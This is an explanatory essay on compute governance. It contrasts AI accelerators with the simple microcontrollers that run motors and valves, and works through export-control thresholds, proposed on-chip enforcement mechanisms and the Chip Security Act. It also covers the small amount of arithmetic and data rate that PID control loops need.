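# How little computing is needed to command dangerous physical equipment

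## Two places to enforce a rule with a chip

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence (AI) by tracking, allocating or restricting the computing power it needs. It focuses on the chips in data centres that train and run large AI models. Much simpler chips control the motors, valves, heaters and pumps in ordinary machines, and rules on AI mostly don't cover them. Comparing one chip of each kind will show roughly how much they differ.

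NVIDIA unveiled Rubin, a chip for data centres, in January 2026. It is a GPU (graphics processing unit), which engineers first built for drawing images and which now does much of the arithmetic in large neural networks. According to NVIDIA's specification, one Rubin carries out 17.5 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers when training a model, and up to 50 quadrillion on 4-bit numbers when running one. It has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). NVIDIA sells the chips in racks of 72 for models with trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The chips only process numbers, and any effects of their output on the physical world happen elsewhere.

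One example on the machine's side is Zilog's Z8FMC16100, an 8-bit motor-control chip that executes at most 10 million instructions a second. *Vector Control of a 3-Phase AC Induction Motor Using the Z8FMC16100 MCU*, Zilog's guide for appliance designers, with a circuit diagram from July 2006, explains how the chip runs a washing machine's 500-watt motor. Every 250 microseconds, the chip samples the current in the motor, calculates how far it is from its target, and adjusts the pulses that feed the windings. About every 2.5 milliseconds, it also compares the motor's speed with the requested speed.

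So Rubin performs about 1.75 billion operations for each instruction of the washing-machine chip. The ratio is rough, because an 8-bit instruction and an operation on an accelerator are different units, but no choice of unit would close a gap of nine orders of magnitude. The small chip also has little time to spare. Each cycle lasts 250 microseconds, enough for at most 2,500 instructions, and the chip's routines fill 224 of those microseconds. Zilog says this way of driving a motor had until then been used mainly on more powerful processors. Its engineers had to simplify the calculations to fit them in, for instance by looking up sines in a table of 128 stored values.

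### The parts of a machine under control

An actuator is a device that turns a command signal into physical action. In a washing machine, the drum motor, the water valve and the heater are all actuators. The controller is whatever determines the command signal. It is often a computer, but it does not have to be. In an old room thermostat, the controller is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and breaks an electrical contact.

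A controller that also measures the results of its commands can run a control loop, in which it repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and corrects the actuator. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the loop as consisting of sensors, controller hardware, actuators (such as valves, breakers, switches and motors) and the signals that pass among them. The definition comes from the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), NIST's manual on protecting the computers that run physical plant. In a kitchen oven, for example, the cook sets the dial to 180 degrees, which engineers call the set point. The sensor reads 170, so the element comes on. If somebody later opens the door and the reading drops, the element comes on again.

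A microcontroller is a small, cheap chip that combines a processor, memory, and input and output circuits, so it can read a sensor and switch an output with few other parts. Television remotes and electric toothbrushes contain them. An accelerator is a high-performance chip built for the arithmetic of training and running large AI models. Rubin is an accelerator. When someone asks a chatbot a question, accelerators in a data centre compute the reply.

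A microcontroller's pins can't supply enough current to turn a drum full of wet clothes. The chip in the washing machine runs at 3.3 volts, and the motor is rated for 350. They are connected by a power stage, the transistors, relays or valves that let a weak command signal switch a large flow of energy. In the washing machine, the power stage is six transistors, plus a few driver chips that raise the signal to the voltage the transistors need. In a refrigerator, it may be a single relay. A bigger motor needs bigger transistors, but the calculation that times them can stay much the same.

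A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips, such as the processor in a phone or the chip in a bank card. A process node is the generation of the chip-making process that a fab uses. Nodes are named in nanometres, but the number no longer corresponds to the size of any feature on the chip (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A new phone's main processor comes from one of the latest nodes, while the chip in a television remote can come from a mature node, meaning an older one with larger features.

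### At the accelerator or at the equipment

Chip-level enforcement means enforcing a rule through a chip, either by controlling who gets the chip or by making it block forbidden work. There are two quite different places to do this: the accelerator that runs the AI and the physical equipment that carries out the action.

The simplest way to enforce a rule at the accelerator is to control who may buy one. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities and institutes, also describe ways of building the rule into the hardware. A chip might exchange data at full speed only with a pre-authorised set of other chips, so that nobody could join thousands of them into a cluster fit for training a very capable model. It might carry a signed digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop when the licence lapses. Or a large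 training run might start only after several parties had each signed for it cryptographically, which they compare to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. They call all of these methods highly speculative and say their feasibility and robustness are unproven. Each method would check a computation, or the collection of chips on which somebody wants to run it.

An equipment gate is a device on a machine that checks each command and lets it reach an actuator only if the check succeeds. It works the same way whether the command comes from a data centre, a microcontroller or a person's hand on a lever. But a gate protects only the machine that has one, whereas a rule at the accelerator covers every program that anybody tries to run there, including programs that will never control a machine.

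Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed enforcing rules in both places. GPUs in data centres would run only programs with a certificate of safety, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate until secure hardware had checked a mathematical proof that the action was safe.

### The argument

Against the hope that either kind of check could settle what machines do, one can put a short argument:

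1. Compute governance targets accelerators.
2. Commanding equipment takes very little computation.
3. Almost anyone can obtain that little.
4. Therefore chip-level enforcement cannot by itself decide which machines act.

Premise 1 describes a deliberate choice. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end, data-centre-grade chips, and the first guardrail they recommend is to exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from governance. They do this partly on principle, for reasons that include privacy, and partly because high-end chips are unusually easy to govern. Large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that can draw over 100 megawatts, and by an estimate they cite, there were only about 140 data centres of that class in 2023. A chip's owner can stop other people from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. One can also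 count chips and measure their performance. Very few firms can make the best ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces.

Some of this holds for a microcontroller too, since it is a physical object that one can count or lock away. But it needs no special building or dedicated power line, and a register of such chips would have to include the ones in kitchen appliances. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance could not reliably cover the hardware needed to create or run a few copies of a low-compute model, and that specialised AI for military use will probably call for other approaches. They are referring to small AI models, and a motor's control loop is much smaller than those.

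The washing machine is fairly good evidence for premise 2, because its method of control was demanding enough that only larger chips had run it before. But it is one motor in one appliance, and vehicles, chemical plants and walking robots would each need to be checked separately.

Premise 3 depends on premise 2, because "that little" means however much computing the equipment requires. If a machine needs a data centre, hardly anyone can supply the computing, and premise 3 is false for that machine. Even for simple chips, a low price is not enough to establish the premise. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite, TSMC and Samsung together had 74.3% of the market for contract chip manufacture across all process nodes, including mature ones. Many other firms could still be able to make a simple chip, but market share alone cannot show that they are.

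The conclusion covers both places of enforcement, but premise 1 is about accelerators only, so the case for equipment has to rest on the other two premises. If controlling a machine takes little computing and anyone can get a suitable controller, then a check inside the original controller is not enough, because a different controller could do the same work without it. How well an equipment gate works therefore depends on how hard it is to reach the actuator by another route, which is determined more by the whole machine than by the chip. If nobody could get around a machine's gate, the argument would fail for that machine, however cheap microcontrollers were.

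The words "by itself" also limit the argument. It doesn't rule out using chip-level enforcement alongside guards, licences, inspections or an interlock, a simple device that blocks a dangerous action unless a physical condition holds, whatever the controller commands. A washing machine has one on its door. The argument also has no bearing on whether controls on accelerators can slow or shape the building of very capable AI models, which is mostly what proponents of these controls want.

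### Regulating a machine and deciding what it should do

The weak point in premise 2 is the word "commanding". The washing machine's microcontroller holds the motor to a speed, but it receives that speed over a serial cable. In Zilog's demonstration, a program with a graphical display stands in for the control panel and sends each request as a single byte. Seven of its bits encode the speed, which allows 128 different requests. Those seven bits contain all the information the chip needs about the purpose of the wash, and all the arithmetic that follows serves to carry out the request.

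Regulating a machine means keeping some quantity, such as speed, temperature, pressure or position, at its target. Deciding what the machine should do means choosing the target, or choosing whether to start the machine at all. The claim that dangerous equipment needs little computing can refer to either task, and evidence that regulating needs little computing is not evidence that deciding does.

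A rule on accelerators cannot keep a machine still when deciding what it does takes no accelerator. A washing machine, for example, can be controlled by a person at the panel, a timer, or a fixed wash-rinse-spin programme written years ago. The same argument applies to all such machines, provided that no effective gate blocks the commands. But a defender of compute governance can fairly reply that the new and worrying part of AI control is the deciding, and that if good decisions need a large model on large computers, a rule on accelerators covers the part that matters. Showing that a motor takes little computing to run does not answer this objection.

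The premise that deciding what a machine should do takes little computing is true for some tasks and false for others. Choosing between a washing machine's cotton and wool cycles takes almost none. Finding a way through an unfamiliar building and picking out one object in it may take a great deal, and people who build machines for such work are buying large amounts of computing. NVIDIA reports a Japanese project with 27,500 Rubin GPUs for what it calls "national physical AI". "Physical AI" is the industry's name for AI that perceives and acts through machines.

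Sastry and colleagues explain that training is the most compute-intensive part of making an AI model, and that a finished model can run on much cheaper hardware. Their example is Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator that can run on a phone, though slowly. A large computer may therefore train a program once, and a small one can then use it for years to make the machine's decisions. Enforcing a rule at the accelerator could restrict the training of such a program, but once copies exist, it can't control the small computers that run them.

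The two senses are easy to confuse because they meet in one signal in a working machine. The byte that sets the speed of a washing-machine motor is the same whether a person, a timer or a language model produced it. An equipment gate that is to treat those sources differently therefore needs evidence of where the command came from, such as a cryptographic signature. It is a mistake to infer that an 8-bit chip can choose where a truck should go because it can turn a motor. Even if choosing the route takes a large model, it does not follow that the truck cannot move without one, since a person may be driving it.

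## What AI chip controls count and what they leave out

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing high-end chips on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentrated supply. They rate computing power high on all four, and the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and human talent) high on none. A microcontroller plainly has two of these properties, excludability and quantifiability, but they are much less useful to a regulator in a small chip than in an accelerator.

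### The four properties in a small chip

AI computing is easier to detect at large scale. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 H100s, NVIDIA's 2022 data-centre accelerator, announced by Amazon's cloud business. The servers alone would draw more than 25 megawatts, and the building, cooling and power supply all leave traces. But some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding one does not reveal which models it runs. A single H100 is far less conspicuous. By the same figures, it accounts for about 1.3 kilowatts, less than many electric kettles use.

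A microcontroller draws well under a watt and doesn't need to be part of a cluster. The machine around it may be easy to see, but the chip is hard to detect from power use. At a pumping station, the pumps use so much electricity that the chip controlling them makes no noticeable difference to the meter reading.

Excludability does carry over from AI chips to microcontrollers, since an owner can lock away either. But denying people access restrains them only if they can't find a replacement, and one microcontroller is much easier to replace than 20,000 H100s.

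A microcontroller's computing power is also easy to quantify, since its data sheet gives its clock speed and memory. With accelerators, more computing for training generally means a more capable model, so the number of operations is a rough guide to what somebody could build. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious about using it as a guide for running finished models, because some uses and users are much riskier than others. For a microcontroller, the operation count is hardly a guide to danger. The same chip at the same speed could run a toothbrush or a valve in a chemical plant, where the danger comes from the valve and what is in the pipe.

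The fourth property, concentrated supply, applies to chips made on the newest process nodes. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. NVIDIA has had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. New suppliers can't appear quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Microcontrollers don't need those nodes or machines, so a regulator who controlled all these bottlenecks would still not control the supply of microcontrollers.

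### The number in the export rules

US export rules use quantifiability to draw a legal line. Their measure is total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak rate of operations multiplied by their bit length:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulates a second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several sizes, the highest result counts. If the formula left out bit length, a chip could double its score by using numbers half as long.

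In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, rewrote the criteria as two simplified paragraphs in entry 3A090 of the US list of controlled goods (Federal Register, 2023). The first covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (roughly TPP per square millimetre of silicon) of at least 5.92. The second covers some less powerful or less dense chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Both paragraphs exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

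BIS has amended the surrounding rules repeatedly since then, mostly to change who needs a licence and how hard it is to get one. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials decide case by case on exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They previously presumed refusal for these chips, and still do for more powerful ones. Among other conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples.

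The newest limit, in force since 19 November 2026, applies to data centres. Exporters need a licence to send listed chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Linked data centres count together, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The summary lists no change to the limits for a single chip. A data centre can also come under the rule later, with chips it already has, if it starts serving such a company, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

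The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the repeal removed the control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The export list therefore no longer has an entry for trained models, which could be moved to smaller computers.

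The H200, a later relative of the H100, performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a data-centre contractor. This figure already counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar result, reporting that 12,000,000 TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 each.

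An 8-bit microcontroller with a 16-megahertz clock runs 16 million cycles a second. If it needs two cycles to multiply two 8-bit numbers and two more to add the product to a running total, it completes 4 million multiply-accumulates a second, or 0.000004 MacTOPS. Its TPP is then 2 × 0.000004 × 8, or 0.000064.

| Chip | Operations a second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, when training a model | 17,500 trillion | 8 | 140,000 |
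| H200 | 989.5 trillion | 16 | 15,832 |
| Microcontroller at 16 MHz | 8 million | 8 | 0.000064 |

The H200's score is about 250 million times the microcontroller's, and Rubin's is about 2.2 billion times. It would take 75 million of these microcontrollers to reach a TPP of 4,800. Even if the chip could do a whole multiply-accumulate in one cycle, it would still be about 19 million times below that threshold. Some robots carry computers that come much closer to it, but an ordinary control loop needs so few multiplications that a threshold based on peak multiplication speed will not cover the chip that runs it.

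Other rules count training operations or transistors, with much the same effect. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). At 8 million operations a second, the microcontroller would need about 40 billion years to do that many. Under US rules, a chip factory must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled. One way to rebut this is to show that the finished chip has no high-bandwidth memory and has fewer transistors than a set limit. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the limit is 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The November rule made the presumption harder for some designers to rebut.

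### Why the small chips are left out

Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up about 0.00026% of all chips made in 2022, or roughly one in 385,000. Sales of these accelerators have grown quickly since, but even a hundredfold increase in their share would make it only about one in 4,000. The total includes memory and other chips that could not control anything. Still, a rule on every chip would have to cover far more chips than a rule on accelerators.

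There are good reasons to leave ordinary chips out. Sastry and colleagues point out that people's social, political and medical lives run partly on computers, so monitoring what computers do could expose a great deal about their owners. They also warn of economic costs. The digital economy accounts for 10% of US output by one official estimate, and it has grown so well partly because most computing needs nobody's permission. A third worry is that authority over computing could help a government suppress dissent or a large company capture its regulator. All three problems would grow if the rules covered ordinary chips, and nearly all the burden would fall on harmless products.

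Controls that leave out small computers can miss dangerous models, because danger does not always rise with the amount of computing. Sastry and colleagues admit that such controls cannot reliably cover small specialised models, some of which could have dangerous capabilities. Training a model on high-quality data for one task can take far less computing than training a general model. Their example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They also expect the problem to grow, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance every year. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models, although the most capable ones at any moment may still need large clusters.

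They also consider regulating how models are used, for example by watching for models with access to critical infrastructure. They expect such rules to be part of any system but don't think they would be enough, because regulators would have trouble finding every small computer that runs a copy, and some harms would spread well beyond the place where the model was running. They therefore want to control development, which uses large computers. This argument is sound for models that need large computers to build. Developing an ordinary motor controller doesn't take large computers, so a rule on accelerators could not have applied at any stage.

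Sastry and colleagues suggest using governable computing to protect society from the risks of ungovernable computing. For example, large, well-regulated AI systems might find software flaws before attackers do. That could help against a small model that writes computer viruses, but it would do less to reduce the danger from a pump whose controller has no AI, unless somebody used the findings to change the pump.

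### Mechanisms built into the accelerator

Export rules mostly govern the sale of a chip or its later use in a data centre. Several proposals would also have the chip itself do some of the checking. Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 mechanisms and graded each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative.

Several of the most readily available controls need no new chips. For billing, cloud companies already record who rents which accelerators and for how long. Software can also detect AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and similar signs. It was 95% accurate in tests across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to hide what they are doing. Power use alone is a less precise sign. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average, but a climate simulation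 can draw much the same.

Proposals for controls on the chip itself are less mature. A small extra processor on the accelerator would store the expiring licence that Sastry and colleagues describe and check that it was still valid. Regulators could then control what people use chips for, whereas today's export controls have to work by country and company, and so block harmless uses too. Sastry and colleagues think such remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, because the power to switch off chips remotely is itself dangerous.

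Embedded off-switches would spread the same kind of check across the whole chip. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each control a circuit the chip can't work without. Each block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and it checks the signature on a new licence before adding more. A block needs a stored key, a source of random numbers and fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, which is under 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

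That overhead is small only because the H100 has so many transistors. Zilog's Z80, an 8-bit processor from 1976 that ran many early home computers, had about 8,500. A single security block could be more than four times as large as the Z80, so a check that takes up almost none of an accelerator could be the biggest part of a very simple controller.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would use a separate "guarantee processor", housed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor every instruction and all the data going in and out. It could count the operations in a training run and enforce a limit. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but all the checking depends on one processor, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down. A cheaper option is to adapt the H100's existing performance counters, which track operations,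 memory accesses and power, and add a maximum set by a licence. NVIDIA built those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers this the weakest of the three designs against a determined adversary.

Ansari rates all these on-chip meters as "requires R&D". He cites a review that found no working prototypes, and a study that expected the leading chip firms to need 18 months to 4 years for development, with 4 more years before enough of the new chips were in use. By these estimates, on-chip metering could be usable in the 2030s, but it can't meter accelerators that people already own.

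### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are closer to use, partly because they require much less of the chip. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip needs a secret key to sign with and a network connection, and accelerators in data centres already have the connection. The check shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing or who is using it.

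Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The bill would require chip tracking, and Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that chipmakers would also have to pass on credible information about diverted chips. That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA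 did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

NVIDIA's later conduct supports Foster. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This shows that location tracking is practical for a company that deals directly with large customers, but it doesn't show that the more ambitious on-chip meters are practical.

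By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland's sources said that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Two other measures were to go with it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

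The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee passed is quite loose about what a chip would have to contain. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic without legal training, quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and the definition expressly includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department could therefore carry out the Act by sending inspectors to count accelerators, without any change to chip design.

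## The arithmetic of a control loop

The export thresholds are far too high to cover the chip in a washing machine, but that doesn't show what else such a chip could run. Counting the operations is one way to test the claim that commanding equipment takes very little computation. A control loop repeats the same few steps, so the number of operations per second is the number in one cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second.

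### One cycle, step by step

Take a motor that turns one joint of a robot arm, with a target position of 90 degrees. In each cycle, the controller goes through five steps:

1. It measures the position. The sensor on the shaft reads 82 degrees.
2. It subtracts the reading from the target, which leaves an error of 8 degrees.
3. It computes a correction.
4. It outputs the new command to the power stage, say 40% of full power.
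5. It waits until a timer starts the next cycle.

The simplest correction is proportional to the error. At 5% of full power per degree, an error of 8 degrees gives 40% power. Suppose the arm is holding a weight, and the motor needs 10% power to keep it up. The proportional rule gives 10% only when the error is 2 degrees, so the arm comes to rest 2 degrees short of its target.

Adding up the error over time fixes this. As long as the arm hangs short, the sum grows and the power rises with it. A further term, based on how fast the error is changing, brakes an arm that is swinging quickly towards its target. PID control (for proportional, integral and derivative) sets the command from all three:

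u(t) = Kp × e(t) + Ki × ∫e(t)dt + Kd × de(t)/dt

Here u is the command and e is the error. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd are fixed numbers that set how strongly each term counts. Atmel's *AVR221* (2006), a guide to PID control on the company's 8-bit microcontrollers, calls the method the industry standard because it is simple and performs well. Engineers built PID controllers from air bellows and analog circuits well before they had microcontrollers.

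A digital chip takes measurements only at intervals, so it replaces the integral with a running sum and the rate of change with the difference between the last two errors. If k numbers the cycles, and Ki and Kd absorb the length of the interval, the command is:

u(k) = Kp × e(k) + Ki × [e(0) + e(1) + … + e(k)] + Kd × [e(k) − e(k−1)]

Writing out the same formula for the previous cycle and subtracting it removes the long sum, except for its newest term. What remains is the incremental form:

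u(k) = u(k−1) + a0 × e(k) + a1 × e(k−1) + a2 × e(k−2)

where a0 = Kp + Ki + Kd, a1 = −Kp − 2Kd, and a2 = Kd. Arm's *PID Motor Control*, part of a free software library from the company that designs the processors in many microcontrollers, uses this version. The chip works out a0, a1 and a2 once, at the start. After that, it needs to keep only six numbers for each motor: these three, the last command and the last two errors.

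For example, let Kp be 5, Ki 0.1 and Kd 20, so that a0 is 25.1, a1 is −45 and a2 is 20. If the error has gone from 10 degrees to 9 and then 8, the command changes by 25.1 × 8 − 45 × 9 + 20 × 10, or −4.2 percentage points, so the controller drives the motor less hard as the arm gets closer.

### Counting the operations

Each cycle takes seven operations: three multiplications and four additions, counting the subtraction that computes the error as an addition. A robot arm with six joints, each corrected 1,000 times a second, therefore needs 7 × 6 × 1,000 = 42,000 operations a second.

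An H100 has about the same peak rate as the H200, roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 24 billion times the rate the arm's six loops require.

The comparison understates the computing the arm's loops need, because a real program does more than the bare arithmetic. The PID routine in *AVR221* takes 877 clock cycles per call and 534 bytes of program memory. An 8-bit chip has to process larger numbers one byte at a time, and the routine also rescales its results and checks them against limits. One of these limits caps the sum of errors. Without it, the sum would keep growing while something blocked the arm, and the arm would lurch past its target once it was free.

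If one 8-bit chip with a 16-megahertz clock runs all six loops in turn, its 6,000 calls a second at 877 cycles each take about 5.3 million cycles, or 33% of its time. The rest has to cover reading the sensors, setting the outputs and any communication. At about 3,000 corrections a second for each joint, the calculation alone would take all the chip's time.

These figures are estimates, because Atmel's routine isn't set up for such a fast loop. It multiplies each gain by 128 and stores the result as a whole number. With a proportional gain of 1, an integral time of one second and a loop cycle of one millisecond, the stored integral gain would be 0.128, which rounds to zero, and the arm would again stop short of its target. *AVR221* suggests rewriting the scaling if the loop cycle is much shorter or longer than a second, which would change the number of clock cycles the routine takes. This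 hardly matters for the comparison with the accelerator, because even if every clock cycle counted as an operation, the H100's peak rate would be nearly 190 million times what the arm needs.

The estimate also leaves out current control, a faster loop that runs inside the position loop for each motor. Zilog's washing-machine chip spends most of its time controlling the current in a single motor. By the same method, six motors would need six such chips, plus another to control the positions. A designer might prefer one faster microcontroller, but neither option requires anything like an accelerator.

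Choosing the gains is harder than applying them. *AVR221* describes a common procedure, the Ziegler–Nichols method. An engineer turns off the integral and derivative terms and raises the proportional gain until the machine oscillates steadily. The engineer then uses that gain and the period of the oscillation to work out all three settings from a short table. The settings often need further adjustment. This takes little computing, but it requires access to the machine and some understanding of how it behaves. PID control can also work badly on machines that are unstable or whose response to a command depends on their current state.

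### What sets the pace of the loop

A control loop has to run fast enough for the process it regulates. Engineers describe the speed of a simple process by its time constant, the time it takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its final value after a sudden change in the command. According to *AVR221* and Microchip's online documentation page *Discrete PID Controller*, the interval between samples should be less than the shortest time constant in the system. In practice, engineers often sample several times faster than that.

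A small motor might have a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and a large furnace one of 10 minutes. The motor's controller might then sample every 2 milliseconds and the furnace's every 30 seconds. A 16-megahertz chip controlling the furnace would run Atmel's PID routine in 55 microseconds and then have nothing to calculate until the next sample. Valenti (2004), in a guide for Microchip, likewise notes that temperature control tolerates a slow controller much better than motor control does.

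Sampling too fast can make control worse. Picuino's *Digital PID controller*, an online tutorial, gives an example in which a sensor reading rises by one point every 50 milliseconds. If the controller samples every 10 milliseconds, four samples out of five show no change and the fifth shows a jump of one point. The controller calculates the rate of change as zero four times and then as 100 points a second, although the true rate is a steady 20. The derivative term therefore gives the actuator a kick every fifth cycle. The tutorial recommends sampling less often.

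The other constraint is delay. Suppose a furnace's heat takes 60 seconds to reach the sensor. A controller that reacts too strongly will keep adding heat during that minute because the reading hasn't changed yet, and the furnace will overshoot its target temperature. Moving the sensor closer to the heater would help far more than a faster chip, which could remove at most the 55 microseconds of calculation, less than a millionth of the total delay.

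More computing can help a little with such a furnace. A controller can run a model of the furnace to predict the effect of heat that is already on its way. But no model can reveal a disturbance that hasn't yet reached a sensor, such as a door that somebody has just opened at the far end.

Timing must also be predictable. The PID formula assumes that errors are measured at equal intervals. If one measurement comes after two intervals instead of one, the difference between the last two errors covers twice the time, and the derivative term is twice as large as it should be. A timer therefore normally starts each cycle, so that small variations in calculation time don't change the spacing.

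A controller that is fast on average can still fail, as an inverted pendulum (a pole balanced on its end) shows. If the pole is 1 metre long with all its weight at the top, a small lean grows by a factor of about 23 every second. With a controller that always responds after 10 milliseconds, a lean grows by about 3% before the response, which is easy to correct. A second controller responds after 0.1 milliseconds in 999 cycles out of 1,000 but takes a full second in the other one. Its average delay is only 1.1 milliseconds, about a ninth of the first controller's, but during the slow cycle a lean of 1 degree can grow to 23 degrees, and the pole will probably fall.

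Accelerators are poorly suited to this work because they get their speed from doing many calculations in parallel, whereas a PID loop does only seven operations and then has to wait for a new measurement. If the accelerator is in a distant data centre, the network also adds a delay that varies from one message to the next. A cheap chip mounted on the machine may therefore regulate it better than a data centre could.

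### How much information a loop needs

In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues looked for the lowest rate, in bits per unit of time, at which feedback can stabilise a given system. The data-rate theorem already gave this rate for linear systems, in which doubling the cause doubles the effect.

The theorem is easiest to follow for a system with a single variable, x, the distance from the target. Without correction, x is multiplied by a fixed number, a, at each step:

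x(k+1) = a × x(k) + u(k)

If a is greater than 1, any error grows until something stops it. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval 1 metre wide. One bit of information, such as "left half", cuts the interval to half a metre. If a is 1.5, the next step stretches it to 0.75 metres. The controller knows more than it did before, and it can keep nudging x towards zero. If a is 3, the half metre stretches to 1.5 metres, and one bit per step is not enough. Each bit halves the uncertainty and each step multiplies it by a, so the controller can keep up only if the number of bits per step, R, satisfies:

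R > log₂|a|

*Control Capacity* (2017) gives another way to picture this. If x is written in binary and a is 2, each step moves every digit one place to the left. Digits that noise had hidden below the binary point move above it, and the controller has to learn them as fast as they appear, or x will grow out of control.

A system with several variables can be unstable in several independent ways. The minimum data rate for keeping it stable is the sum of log₂ of the growth factor for each. *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2003) credits this result to Nair and Evans. Variables that settle by themselves add nothing to the sum. A furnace left at a fixed power eventually reaches a steady temperature, so keeping it stable requires no data, although holding it at a chosen temperature still takes measurements.

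Tatikonda and Mitter proved the result for disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that never exceed some limit, while Nair and Evans proved it for disturbances that can be arbitrarily large, according to *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009).

In continuous time, an error grows at a rate A, so that after t seconds it is e^(At) times as large. Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, give the corresponding minimum, in bits a second:

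R ≥ A / ln 2

The two forms agree. If the controller samples every T seconds, the growth factor a is e^(AT), so the minimum is log₂ a = AT / ln 2 bits per sample. At 1/T samples per second, that is A / ln 2 bits per second, whatever the value of T. Sampling more often reduces the bits needed in each sample but not the minimum per second.

For an inverted pendulum of length l with all its weight at the top, the growth rate A is √(g/l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a length of 1 metre, A is √9.81, or about 3.13 per second. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives a minimum of about 4.5 bits a second, because the lean doubles about 4.5 times a second and each doubling requires one bit. A pole a quarter as long falls twice as fast and needs about 9 bits a second.

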